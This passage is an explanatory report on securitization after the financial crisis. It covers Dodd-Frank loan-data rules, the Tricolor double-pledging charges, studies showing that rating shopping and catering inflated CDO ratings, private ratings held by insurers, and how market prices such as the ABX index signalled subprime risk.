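The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis, led the SEC to write new rules on loan data. Since 2011, anyone who sells asset-backed bonds to the public has had to review the loans first, well enough to be reasonably sure that the prospectus describes them correctly. Under rules adopted in 2014, sellers of publicly registered bonds backed by mortgages or car loans must publish standardized data on each loan. If a seller of rated bonds hires an outside firm to inspect the loans, the seller must disclose the findings at least five business days before the first sale, and the firm must certify its work to the rating agencies.

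These rules make it harder for a bank to withhold a bad inspection report. But they do not require the agencies to check the loans, and sellers can avoid the loan-level disclosure by selling only to large institutions in a private offering.

Tricolor, a Texas company that made subprime car loans and sold bonds backed by them, went bankrupt in September 2025. Its collapse involved a different kind of false record. On 18 August 2026 the SEC charged three former executives with fraud, including chief executive Daniel Chu and chief financial officer Jerome Kollar (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Charges Former Executives With Fraud in Connection With $1.9 Billion Collapse*). The SEC says that Tricolor pledged the same car loans to several lenders and bond deals at once, and that bond investors are still owed about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). It also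 accuses the executives of filling bond pools with dead loans and hiding an $800 million shortfall in collateral (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*).

Federal prosecutors have brought a separate criminal case. The former chief operating officer pleaded guilty in June 2026, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. Chu is fighting the charges. In August a judge refused to dismiss the most serious count, that he ran a criminal enterprise (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*), and in September he asked the court to exclude evidence from searches of his communications.

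Double pledging, in which a lender pledges the same loans to two creditors, can go unnoticed even when someone checks each loan's details. If a lender pledges the same $100 million of loans twice, both creditors can receive accurate records of real borrowers who are making their payments, yet there is only $50 million of loans for each. To find the problem, someone has to compare the two creditors' lists.

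## Did the agencies' fees and competition inflate the ratings?

The banks that supplied the unchecked loan data also chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Critics suspect the agencies gave generous ratings to keep this business, and research on CDOs partly supports them. S&P regularly gave AAA ratings to more debt than its own model allowed, and both S&P and Moody's went further beyond their models when the other agency's assumptions were looser. But these departures from the models explain only a small part of the losses, because the models themselves underestimated the risk. It is harder to establish whether fees also made the models too lenient, though some evidence from inside S&P suggests they did.

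Structured products brought Moody's 44 percent of its revenue in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Zhou and Kumar (2012) point out in *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* that an agency has thousands of corporate clients and can lose one without much harm, but that a few large banks arranged most structured products. Each of those banks could take a lot of business to another agency.

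Zhou and Kumar also cite default rates for AAA securities between 1980 and 2010, which were about 20.5 percent for CDO tranches, 3.75 percent for RMBS and 0.16 percent for corporate bonds. The agencies therefore gave their most generous ratings in their most lucrative business. But issuers also paid for ratings on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and only 0.12 percent of those rated AAA defaulted. The worst ratings were on bonds that depended on house prices, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of fees from the effect of a mistaken view of housing.

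### Shopping and catering

In rating shopping, a bank asks several agencies for their preliminary views and hires the most lenient. In rating catering, a stricter agency loosens its standards to avoid losing the deal.

Ratings shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a deal needs 20 percent credit support to deserve a AAA rating, and each of two agencies is equally likely to ask for 18 or 22 percent. Both agencies are right on average, but a bank that always picks the lower figure will get 18 percent three times out of four, and 19 percent on average. If an agency that wanted 22 percent caters to the bank by matching its rival's 18, investors see two AAA ratings that seem to confirm each other.

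Shopping and catering call for different remedies. If banks only shop for the best rating, regulators could require them to disclose every agency they consulted, and investors could allow for the ratings they never saw. Disclosure does less to prevent catering, because the stricter agency relaxes its standards instead of issuing a lower rating that the bank would have to hide.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes former Moody's managers who described both kinds of pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky said he managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal while he ran the group rating CDOs of asset-backed securities. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said bankers were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency" to get their way on a disputed point.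 Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank could also pay a small fee to end its contract with an agency and keep the unwanted rating secret.

### More AAA debt than the model allowed

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing an agency's ratings with its own model's results. For each CDO, the model estimated a level of losses that the pool should be no more likely to exceed than a AAA bond is to default. If that level was 30 percent, the agency could, under the model, rate the other 70 percent of the deal AAA.

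*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, makes this comparison for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. It does not name the agency, but their later paper with Jordan Nickerson identifies it as S&P. The model column below is calculated from the other two.

| What the CDO held | Number of CDOs | AAA share the model allowed | Actual AAA share | Difference, in percentage points |
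|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | 373 | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 |
| Loans to companies | 393 | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| Other bonds | 96 | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 54 | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 |
| All | 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 |

The AAA tranches were 19 percent larger than the model implied. The difference was 12.1 percentage points of the whole deal, which the study's abstract describes as the tranches being 12.1 percent larger.

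S&P exceeded the AAA share its model allowed by the most in CDOs where that share was lowest. In the lowest fifth of CDOs by this measure, the model allowed AAA ratings on 42.6 percent of the deal, but S&P gave them to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, S&P added almost nothing to what the model allowed, and 85.3 percent of the deal was rated AAA. As a result, CDOs with very different risks had fairly similar shares of AAA debt.

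The agencies can reasonably reply that a committee decides each rating and may consider factors the model leaves out, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance on the bonds, and emergency sources of cash. But Griffin and Tang found that these three factors together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in S&P's additions, after controlling for the model's result and the CDO's overcollateralization. CDOs with more overcollateralization, which should make them safer, received smaller additions.

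CDOs with larger additions suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, even when Griffin and Tang compared CDOs of the same type and year. The effect was moderate. In their estimate with the most controls, an addition of 12.1 points went with about 26 percent higher odds of a worse downgrade. A careful committee might also distrust extreme model results and move them toward the average, but if S&P's committees had done this well, larger additions would not have predicted worse downgrades.

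S&P also used a looser standard for AAA than the one it had published. Before April 2007, only about 1 percent of its AAA CDO ratings met the published limit on default risk, and more than 90 percent met only the limit for AA. From April, nearly all new CDOs met the AAA limit, but S&P kept the looser standard for existing deals. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. S&P had been stricter than its published standard for ratings of BBB and below, which a wish to favour issuers does not easily explain. Those ratings covered only 5 percent of the rated debt, however.

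If S&P had followed both its model and its published standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. Griffin and Tang estimate that the higher ratings added about $86 billion to the value of the 916 CDOs.

For mortgage CDOs, though, following the model more strictly would have made little difference to the final losses. With the actual AAA share of 79.8 percent, the 65 percent loss that Cordell and colleagues estimated would wipe out about 56 percent of the AAA debt. With the 71.7 percent share that the model allowed, it would wipe out about 51 percent. Applying the published default standard as well would have cut the AAA share to roughly 69 percent and the loss on that debt to about 49 percent. This calculation treats all mortgage CDOs as one average deal, but it suggests that most of the error came from the model and its inputs.

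### How S&P and Moody's responded to each other

Griffin and Tang could not explain S&P's additions by the features of the deals, so they and Nickerson looked at Moody's, S&P's main competitor. They began with 2,790 CDOs. Both Moody's and S&P had rated most of the AAA debt. When both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

CDOs with AAA ratings from two agencies defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one of the two. If banks had simply shopped among honest agencies, the CDOs with two ratings should have done better, because they had passed two tests. Investors seem to have expected them to do better, since they accepted lower interest on them. Other evidence is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite for asset-backed securities, where tranches with a single rating were downgraded more, but their data ended in January 2008, before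 many of the downgrades. In the study of 916 CDOs, the number of agencies made no difference to later downgrades after allowing for the year of issue.

The stronger evidence of catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' inputs. The agencies gave these deals nearly identical ratings, but on the same deal their default probabilities differed by an average of 30 percent and their default correlations by 57 percent. When run through the same model, the two sets of inputs produced AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5 percent.

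Each agency responded to its rival's assumptions, which it would not have done if it had judged each deal independently. When Moody's assumptions justified 10 percent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7 percent more than its own model justified. When S&P's assumptions justified 10 percent more than Moody's, Moody's allowed 3.5 percent more than its model justified. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one agency about the other's preliminary view.

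Larger additions by either agency predicted later downgrades. This counts against an innocent explanation that Griffin and colleagues acknowledge, which is that both agencies may have had information their models left out, and one agency's lower risk estimate may have reflected facts that the other's committee also knew. Additions made for those reasons should have made the ratings more accurate. When S&P had judged a CDO's bonds riskier than Moody's had, S&P also later downgraded that CDO further than Moody's did. S&P's original doubts had therefore been useful, but it had set them aside when it gave the rating.

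### Two teams at one agency

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, also compared two groups of analysts within S&P. The ratings team worked with the bankers and helped win business. The surveillance team monitored the CDOs after the sale and had less reason to please clients. Both teams used the same model, so their results could differ only if their inputs did. The main sample contained 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

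The surveillance team's measure of correlation was on average 14.9 percent higher than the ratings team's. It judged the CDO's bonds to be at least one step worse than the ratings team had in 36.8 percent of cases, and at least one step better in 9.9 percent. Its inputs were also better at predicting later downgrades.

The surveillance team's inputs changed the model's overall results only slightly, raising the losses that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5 percent of the pool to about 34 percent. But with those inputs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the agency's test in 19.7 percent of the CDOs.

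Such a small change could affect so many deals because banks had free access to the agencies' software and often built CDOs that only just passed the AAA test. For example, a tranche that can survive losses of 30.7 percent passes if the test requires 30 percent, but fails if that requirement rises by 1.6 percentage points.

The gap between the teams also appeared in CDOs that had bought nearly all their bonds before the agency rated them. Managers often kept buying bonds after the rating, which may have made some pools worse before the surveillance team saw them, but these purchases cannot fully explain the gap. The gap was also generally larger in the years before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, so the collapse did not cause it. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency protected its high ratings by ignoring its surveillance team. They did not observe anyone deciding to do so, but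 a shared belief in rising house prices cannot easily explain why two teams at the same company used different inputs.

### Standards for mortgage securities

The CDO studies provide little evidence about the much larger market for RMBS. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals with 12.1 million loans, nearly 90 percent of such deals issued from 2001 to 2007. They estimated how much credit support the agencies required for a given level of risk, adjusting for loan quality and other protection in the deal.

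The credit support that the agencies required for loans of equal risk rose from 2001 to 2004, then fell significantly between early 2005 and mid-2007. Actual credit support in subprime deals stayed roughly flat in those later years, while the loans became much riskier. This weakens Moody's defence that it had raised credit support by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006, because across the market the increases came mostly before 2005, when they were less needed.

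The ratings still contained useful information. Deals with worse loans tended to have more credit support, as they should. But deals with many low-documentation loans performed worse than their ratings implied, and so did deals whose borrowers had low credit scores and small down payments. Both patterns appeared in every year from 2001, and investors could have seen them in public data before the crisis.

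Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about incentives. Economic theory predicts that an agency will lower its standards when business is booming, because the fees it can earn now outweigh the later damage to its reputation. Standards did fall when the number of deals peaked. But optimism about house prices also peaked around then, and it would have led an honest analyst to ask for less credit support. The pattern in low-documentation deals is slightly stronger evidence that incentives mattered, since theory also predicts more inflation where investors find a security hard to assess. But the same pattern would be expected if analysts did not know how to judge such loans.

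Zhou and Kumar describe a study by He, Qian and Strahan of whether the agencies favoured their biggest clients. The study compared mortgage securities from the top tenth of issuers by market share with those from all other issuers. Prices later fell by similar amounts in both groups for securities issued from 2000 to 2003, but for those issued from 2004 to 2006, the large issuers' securities fell significantly more, even after allowing for their initial ratings and the quality of their loans. The large issuers' bonds also paid higher interest, which indicates that investors had partly expected the larger falls, so bad luck is less likely to explain the whole gap.

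### Evidence from inside the agencies

Internal documents sometimes show what the analysts were thinking, which statistics cannot do. The most direct is the March 2005 email in the Senate hearing record about S&P delaying its LEVELS model to protect market share. If its writer was right, competition influenced the model itself, and comparing ratings with the model's results would not reveal that bias.

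The SEC found the best-known message when it examined the agencies in 2008. In it, an analyst worried that her firm's model captured only half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In testimony to Congress that year, Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, blamed competition for market share and said it had been "relatively easy for the major banks to play the agencies off one another".

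Moody's ratings from the second half of 2007 are also hard to defend. Moody's began its mass downgrades on 10 July, but it still gave Aaa to about 90 percent of what it rated after that date. Better loans or more protection against losses can justify a high Aaa share, but by then Moody's had seen its recent ratings fail, as Kolchinsky told his superiors in August.

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. He pointed out that the SEC's examination had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. The examination covered more than two million emails, and the few embarrassing ones that critics kept quoting are weak evidence about thousands of ratings. The studies of CDOs are stronger evidence because they found the same tendency across hundreds of deals.

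The strongest alternative explanation is that rating analysts were as optimistic about house prices as the managers who bought second homes in 2005. Such analysts would have given generous ratings without any pressure from clients. The banks also kept many of the highest-rated CDO tranches and lost heavily on them, whereas a bank that knew the ratings were inflated would normally want to sell the bonds.

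This argument is weaker than it looks. A AAA rating reduced the capital a bank had to hold against a bond, so even a bank that planned to keep its bonds had a reason to want the rating. The bankers who negotiated with the agencies also did not personally bear the bank's losses. And optimism about housing would not lead an agency to allow more AAA debt whenever its rival was more lenient. Most plausibly, optimism caused most of the error, and competition made it worse and discouraged the agencies from correcting it.

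### The settlements and the Dodd-Frank Act

Investors who sued the agencies had a difficult case because they had to show that the agency knew its rating was misleading, that they had reasonably relied on the rating, and that the rating had contributed to their losses. The agencies had long defended their ratings as free speech. By 2012 several courts had rejected that defence for structured products, because the ratings had gone privately to small groups of investors.

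In 2015, S&P agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, a group of states and a California pension fund. It acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models. In 2017, Moody's settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $864 million and acknowledged that it had rated subprime tranches with internal tools that departed from its published method. Neither company admitted breaking the law. S&P's acknowledgment directly supports the suspicion that fees influenced ratings, but Moody's is mainly about undisclosed methods, which an agency might use for other reasons, such as saving time.

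The Dodd-Frank Act left the issuer-pays model in place, and banks still choose their agencies. In May 2010 the Senate had voted for a board, overseen by the SEC, that would choose which agencies rated each structured deal. This would have stopped banks from shopping for ratings and left agencies little reason to cater to them. In the final law, Congress instead asked the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its report in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* list.

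The act did tighten supervision. The SEC must now examine every registered agency each year, and the agencies must keep and enforce internal controls over how they set ratings. The act also made it easier to bring some fraud cases. Soon after it passed, the SEC issued a report on Moody's but declined to sue because it was unsure whether the conduct had a close enough connection to the United States. A-Team Insight reports that under the new law, federal courts can hear such a case if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States, or if the fraud could be foreseen to have a substantial effect there.

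Congress still forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, though the SEC can punish an agency for departing from its stated method. In its January staff report on the agencies, the SEC (2025) stresses that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

Agencies continued to depart from their stated methods after the crisis. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $77 million in sanctions over its ratings of bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The SEC found that in 2011 S&P had described one method to investors and used a more lenient one. The SEC's 2013 examinations found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four smaller ones had not kept analysts separate from the business side, according to Carrier Management (2013).

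The examinations that ended in September 2024 found similar problems at some agencies. Rules now require an agency to record why its rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the result of an important model. This would have forced S&P to explain its additions to CDOs. A large agency and a medium-sized one each failed to keep such a record for a security the examiners reviewed. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed with an analyst the need to change many ratings, and the agency then hurriedly called a committee meeting to act on them. These are single cases from samples, so they do not show how common the problems are or whether the ratings were too high.

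### Private ratings for insurers

The concern about inflated ratings has since moved to private credit, which is loans to companies from investment funds and other lenders outside the public bond market. Much of this debt has private ratings, which an agency shares only with the issuer or selected investors. Insurers are major users of these ratings because American regulators set how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond partly by its rating.

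Private ratings may create a worse conflict of interest than the one before 2007. Issuers paid for the ratings on mortgage bonds, but a cautious investor still wanted an accurate one. An insurer that wants to hold less capital benefits from a generous rating, and so does the borrower. If both want a high rating and nobody outside the deal can see it, little restrains the agency except its reputation with regulators.

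Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. SEC staff report that most come from Egan-Jones and KBRA (Kroll). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state insurance regulators, had accepted agencies' ratings with no test of quality beyond SEC registration. In 2024 it adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings and began planning checks on the agencies to reduce what it called "blind reliance".

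In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that ratings on loans held by American insurers may have been systematically inflated. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026), the bank said that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private ratings for a quarter of their investments in 2024. The article also cites a Moody's estimate that American insurers held $807 billion of opaque or hard-to-sell assets at the end of 2025, a fifth of their holdings. That total includes assets with no outside rating, so it overstates the amount that depends on private ratings. Moody's also competes with the agencies that issue most private ratings.

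The agencies have argued about this in public. The *Financial Times* called the dispute a "public brawl" in a May 2025 headline, which the European agency Scope Ratings (2026) included in a submission to the European Union's markets regulator. In July 2025, KBRA responded to doubts about private ratings by reporting that its private ratings of structured products had scored 97.7 percent on its own measure of stability since 2011, compared with 96 percent for its public ones. It also says it uses the same methods and staff for both.

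Stability is a poor test of a rating's accuracy. AAA CDO tranches were also about as stable as AAA corporate bonds in their early years, before the downgrades of 2007. An agency can keep a rating stable by failing to revise it, and outsiders can rarely challenge a private rating because they cannot see it. A better test would compare losses on privately and publicly rated debt of the same grade, preferably after a recession.

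In its April summary of the market for CDOs backed by company loans, Egan-Jones (2026) said it tended to view their credit quality more positively than other agencies did. It may be right, but a bank shopping for ratings would look for an agency with that view. Egan-Jones has sought permission to rate asset-backed securities as a registered agency on and off since 2013, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ratings*. The SEC turned down its latest application on 12 August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to address the SEC's concerns, and that the decision did not affect insurance regulators' recognition of its ratings.

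## Did market prices show more risk than the ratings did?

Market prices showed more risk than the ratings did, but mostly among lower-rated bonds. Investors demanded higher yields on some of the bonds that later did badly, and the cost of insuring BBB− subprime bonds rose sharply more than four months before the mass downgrades of July 2007. Prices of AAA mortgage securities gave much less warning, and when they fell, they implied far larger losses than the bonds later suffered.

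Critics who call the bonds mispriced can mean several different errors, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose a AAA bond pays 0.20 percentage points a year more than a completely safe one. If its buyers expect defaults to cost them 0.01 points a year and the right figure is 0.30, they have underestimated the expected loss. If 0.01 is right, they may still have accepted too little extra yield for a bond that fails only in a slump, when losses hurt most. And if a frightened owner later sells the bond for 40 cents on the dollar and it goes on to repay 95, the sale price was too low.

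### Yields on new bonds

A bond's yield spread is the extra interest it pays over a benchmark such as government debt. If investors had relied only on ratings, bonds with the same rating and similar terms would have paid about the same spread. If spreads differed and the bonds with higher spreads later did worse, investors had noticed something the ratings left out.

The economist Manuel Adelino tested this in 2009. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) reports his finding that spreads helped predict defaults even after allowing for the rating. The link was weaker among AAA bonds than in the lower grades. That makes sense, because buyers of BBB tranches expect to be among the first to lose money and have good reason to study the loans, while buyers of AAA tranches pay to avoid that work. Yields were therefore least informative about the AAA tranches, which made up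 about 90 percent of the money invested.

Jie He and colleagues found some caution among AAA buyers when they compared large issuers' mortgage bonds with similar ones from small issuers. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the large issuers' bonds paid spreads about 10 percent higher, or about 0.15 percentage points a year on an average spread of 1.47 points. The gap was similar for AAA and lower-rated bonds, and there was no significant gap in the earlier years.

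Investors also seem to have suspected rating shopping. Among bonds below AAA, those with a single rating yielded about 9 percent more than those rated by all three agencies, and those with two ratings yielded about 4 percent more. When agencies disagreed about a bond, its spread was about 10 percent higher. AAA bonds from more complicated deals also paid more.

These differences were too small to compensate investors for what followed. The bonds had an average expected life of 5.6 years, so an extra 0.15 points a year would add up to less than 1 percent of the principal. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-year bonds had fallen about 10 percent more than those of similar bonds from small issuers. Allowing for the initial yield reduced this gap only slightly. He and colleagues' results therefore suggest that investors knew which bonds were riskier but not how much riskier. However,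 the price comparison covers only 9,299 tranches, mostly from larger deals, and prices in April 2009 reflected the panic as well as expected defaults.

Investors also differed in how far they trusted the AAA label, as Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam found among insurers and mutual funds. In later work on mutual funds, the three economists found that inexperienced managers held about twice as much in securities linked to subprime and similar mortgages as experienced managers did. Inexperienced managers who had lived through severe or recent losses behaved more like the experienced ones. All the managers could see the same ratings and buy much the same loan data, so the difference probably came from how willing they were to doubt the label.

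### Bonds that fail only in a slump

An investor can estimate a bond's expected loss correctly and still pay too much for it. *Why Highly-Rated CDO Tranches are a Bad Bet*, a blog post, gives the example of two AAA bonds with the same very low chance of default. Bond X defaults more or less at random, while Bond Y defaults only in an economic catastrophe. If Bond X defaults in an ordinary year, its owner probably still has a job and other investments that are doing well. When Bond Y defaults, the owner's shares have also collapsed and money is hard to borrow, so each dollar lost hurts more. Investors should therefore demand a higher yield from Bond Y.

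A rating cannot tell the two bonds apart, because it does not cover what else would be going wrong when a bond defaults.

Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of "The Bear's Lair"*, gives a formula that shows how much this can matter:

spread = −(1/T) × ln{1 − L × N[N⁻¹(p) + θ√T]}

Here p is the actual chance of default within T years, L is the share of the investment lost in a default, ln is the natural logarithm, and N and N⁻¹ mean the same as in Vasicek's formula. The Sharpe ratio, θ, is the extra return investors expect from an asset for each unit of risk. In standard theory, it is higher for assets that move closely with the market, because diversification cannot remove their risk.

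The table applies the formula to a bond that would lose 55 percent in a default. The bond's chance of defaulting within ten years is 0.63 percent, Moody's historical figure for Aaa companies.

| Sharpe ratio θ | Actual chance of default | Chance of default implied by the price | Yield spread, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.63% | 3.1% | 0.17 |
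| 0.4 | 0.63% | 10.9% | 0.62 |

All three bonds default equally often and should have the same rating, but the third should pay more than three times the spread of the second. Collin-Dufresne puts the ratio for a typical Baa company at about 0.22, because roughly half of the company's risk is specific to it, while a senior tranche of a large, diversified pool depends almost entirely on the economy.

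Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, argue that banks could profit from investors who judged bonds by their ratings. If such an investor will pay the same price for any AAA bond, the cheapest one to supply is a bond whose losses all fall in the worst possible economy. Pooling and tranching come close to producing such a bond.

To test whether investors had overpaid, Coval and colleagues studied the CDX, an index of the cost of insuring the debts of 125 large American companies. Traders could buy and sell tranches of this index, such as the one covering losses from 7 to 10 percent of the pool. Coval and colleagues modelled how much the pool would lose at each possible level of the stock market five years later. They then used the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index to calculate what investors would pay for a dollar received if the market ended at each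 of those levels. A put option pays out if the market falls below a set level, so its price shows what investors will pay for protection against that fall.

Judged by option prices, senior tranches paid far too little for their risk from September 2004 to September 2007. An investor could have earned four to five times the spread of a AAA tranche by taking a similar risk in the options market. Most senior tranches still looked overpriced when Coval and colleagues assumed that the stock market could not fall more than 60 percent in five years, so the result did not depend on the most extreme crashes.

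Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) replied in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations* that the model was at fault. They found it puzzling that the hedge funds and investment banks in this market, many of which also traded options, would make such a simple mistake.

Their reply depends on whether companies fail one by one, which causes losses in the bottom tranche, or together in a slump, which causes losses in the senior ones. Coval and colleagues had fitted their model only to the price of five-year insurance, and a model of that kind produces hardly any defaults in the early years. A similar model that Collin-Dufresne and colleagues built priced one-year insurance on the index at 0.01 percentage points, but the market price was 0.14. Investors evidently feared that single companies might fail suddenly.

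Collin-Dufresne and colleagues therefore added sudden failures to their model and fitted it to insurance prices for every period from one to five years. This assigned more of the expected losses to the bottom tranche and less to the senior ones. The table shows average spreads before the crisis, in percentage points a year. The figures from Coval and colleagues cover a somewhat shorter period.

| Pool losses the tranche covers | Actual spread | Fair spread, Coval and colleagues | Fair spread, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues |
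|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7% | 1.17 | 2.67 | 0.78 |
| 7–10% | 0.28 | 1.50 | 0.26 |
| 10–15% | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 15–30% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

In the revised model, the spreads on senior tranches are roughly in line with option prices. That model also includes a small risk of catastrophe, which Collin-Dufresne and colleagues set to match the price of the safest tranche. Fair spreads on the senior tranches are slightly lower without this risk, so the catastrophe risk does not explain why the two papers disagree.

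Seo and Wachter (2016) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* They inferred from option prices how likely investors thought an economic disaster was, and used that probability to price the tranches. The probability was close to zero before the crisis and about 4 percent a year in September 2008. These estimates could account for both the low spreads during the boom and the high spreads during the crisis.

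These replies weaken the claim that buyers of corporate tranches ignored systematic risk, but they show only that tranche prices were consistent with option prices. If investors were wrong to think a disaster almost impossible, insurance against one was too cheap in both markets, and comparing the two would not reveal the mispricing. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues say they are not judging whether the overall level of prices was right.

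Both sides also studied company debt, not mortgages, and there was no large market in options on house prices to provide a similar benchmark. Lehman's analysts gave a housing "meltdown" a 5 percent chance in 2005, which allows a rough check. Subprime AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 0.7 percent by the end of 2013. A 5 percent chance of that loss, spread over five years, costs an investor 0.007 percentage points a year. The AAA tranches in the New Century deal paid 0.07 to 0.24 points above LIBOR, at least ten times as much, so most of that spread was left to compensate investors for the risk of losses in a crash. Senior AAA tranches of CDOs from 2006 lost 67 percent on average, so the same calculation gives an expected cost of 0.67 points a year, before any compensation for that risk. CDO buyers' main mistake was probably to underestimate the expected loss.

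### The ABX index in early 2007

Until 2006, investors had no public price in which they could have seen the risk of subprime bonds. Many of the bonds rarely traded, and when they did, the buyer and seller agreed on a price privately. Ospina and Uhlig could not assemble a history of transaction prices for individual deals.

The ABX index, which began in January 2006, gave the market a common price for insurance on subprime mortgage bonds. Each series covered bonds from 20 subprime deals issued in the same half-year, with separate indexes for different ratings. Traders quoted the index like the price of a bond with a face value of 100. At a price of 90, insuring $100 of these bonds cost $10 upfront plus a fixed yearly premium. The lower the index, the more investors feared losses.

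On 27 February 2007, the index for BBB− bonds created in the second half of 2006 fell to 62.25, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the blog post *How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?* (2007). It recovered somewhat, then fell to a new low of 62.12 in June, the month before the mass downgrades began.

At a price of 62.25, a buyer of insurance had to pay $37.75 up front for every $100 of bonds. Fitch estimated that a BBB− bond had a 7.26 percent chance of defaulting within ten years, so even if every default wiped out the whole bond, the expected loss would be only $7.26 per $100. Part of the difference was a reward for bearing risk, but investors clearly no longer believed the rating. They were still too optimistic, because BBB subprime bonds issued from 2006 to 2008 eventually lost about 87 percent.

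The index for AAA bonds stayed close to 100 until the summer of 2007. This was consistent with the fall in the BBB− index, because a pool loss of 8 percent could wipe out the BBB tranches of a subprime deal without causing losses in the AAA tranches. Prices in February implied losses of roughly that kind.

The February price was a much clearer warning about AAA tranches of CDOs. If a CDO's bonds lost 37.75 percent of their value and its AAA tranches had credit support of 25 percent, those tranches as a group would lose 17 percent:

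(37.75 − 25) ÷ 75 = 17 percent.

The calculation is rough, because the index price included a reward for risk and many CDOs also held older or better bonds. But anyone with access to the index could have done it. Moody's and S&P still gave AAA ratings to tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 that April.

Some professional investors also missed the warning in market prices. Ralph Cioffi, who ran two mortgage hedge funds at Bear Stearns, had bet that CDOs would keep their value. *How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?* describes his losses when some of those CDOs fell in value. Both funds collapsed in the summer of 2007.

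### Why the sceptics did not move prices sooner

For most of the boom, investors who doubted the bonds had few practical ways to bet against them, which helps explain why prices didn't fall earlier. To profit from a fall in a company's share price, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. This is hard to do with a mortgage tranche that may be worth only $12 million and sits untraded in an insurer's portfolio. A sceptic could refuse to buy the bond, but this barely affected the price if there were enough optimists to buy the whole issue.

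In 2005, banks agreed on a standard contract for credit default swaps on mortgage bonds. The ABX index followed a few months later. Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, was among the first to use the swaps, and began buying them as insurance on subprime bonds in 2005. John Paulson made a larger bet. Living Economics, an educational website, reports that his insurance on the riskiest tranches cost only $1 for every $100 covered, and that his firm made $20 billion.

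At that price, the insurance looks like a very good bet. If the premium is $1 a year and a crash would pay $87, the insurance is worth buying whenever the yearly chance of a crash is more than about 1.1 percent. Lehman's analysts, who were not pessimists, put the chance of flat or falling house prices at 20 percent.

A fund that bet against the bonds had to keep paying premiums until the crash came. Suppose a fund with $100 million buys insurance on $1 billion of bonds. It pays $10 million a year, so its investors lose 10 percent of their original investment every year that house prices keep rising. If the crash comes in the third year, the fund collects $870 million. If its investors withdraw in the second year, it collects nothing, even though its manager was right about the bonds. Burry's investors did lose patience, and he had to restrict withdrawals to keep his position. A fund that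 started in 2003 would have paid premiums for about four years, if it could have found someone to sell it the insurance.

Even after sceptics could buy insurance, their demand did not raise its price as much as one might expect, because synthetic CDOs, which held swaps in place of bonds, readily sold this insurance. The agencies rated most of these CDOs' tranches AAA, so plenty of investors were willing to take the other side of the sceptics' bets for a modest return.

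The bets against the housing market therefore helped to create more AAA securities that depended on it. A pessimist's sale normally lowers the price and warns other investors, but here the premiums that sceptics paid for insurance became income for new CDOs. The cost of insurance stayed low until investors began to doubt the CDOs themselves. Betting against the ABX then became so profitable that *Not Quite Out of the Woods* (Rose-Smith, 2008) suggested it as the trade of the year for 2007.

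### How low AAA prices fell in the panic

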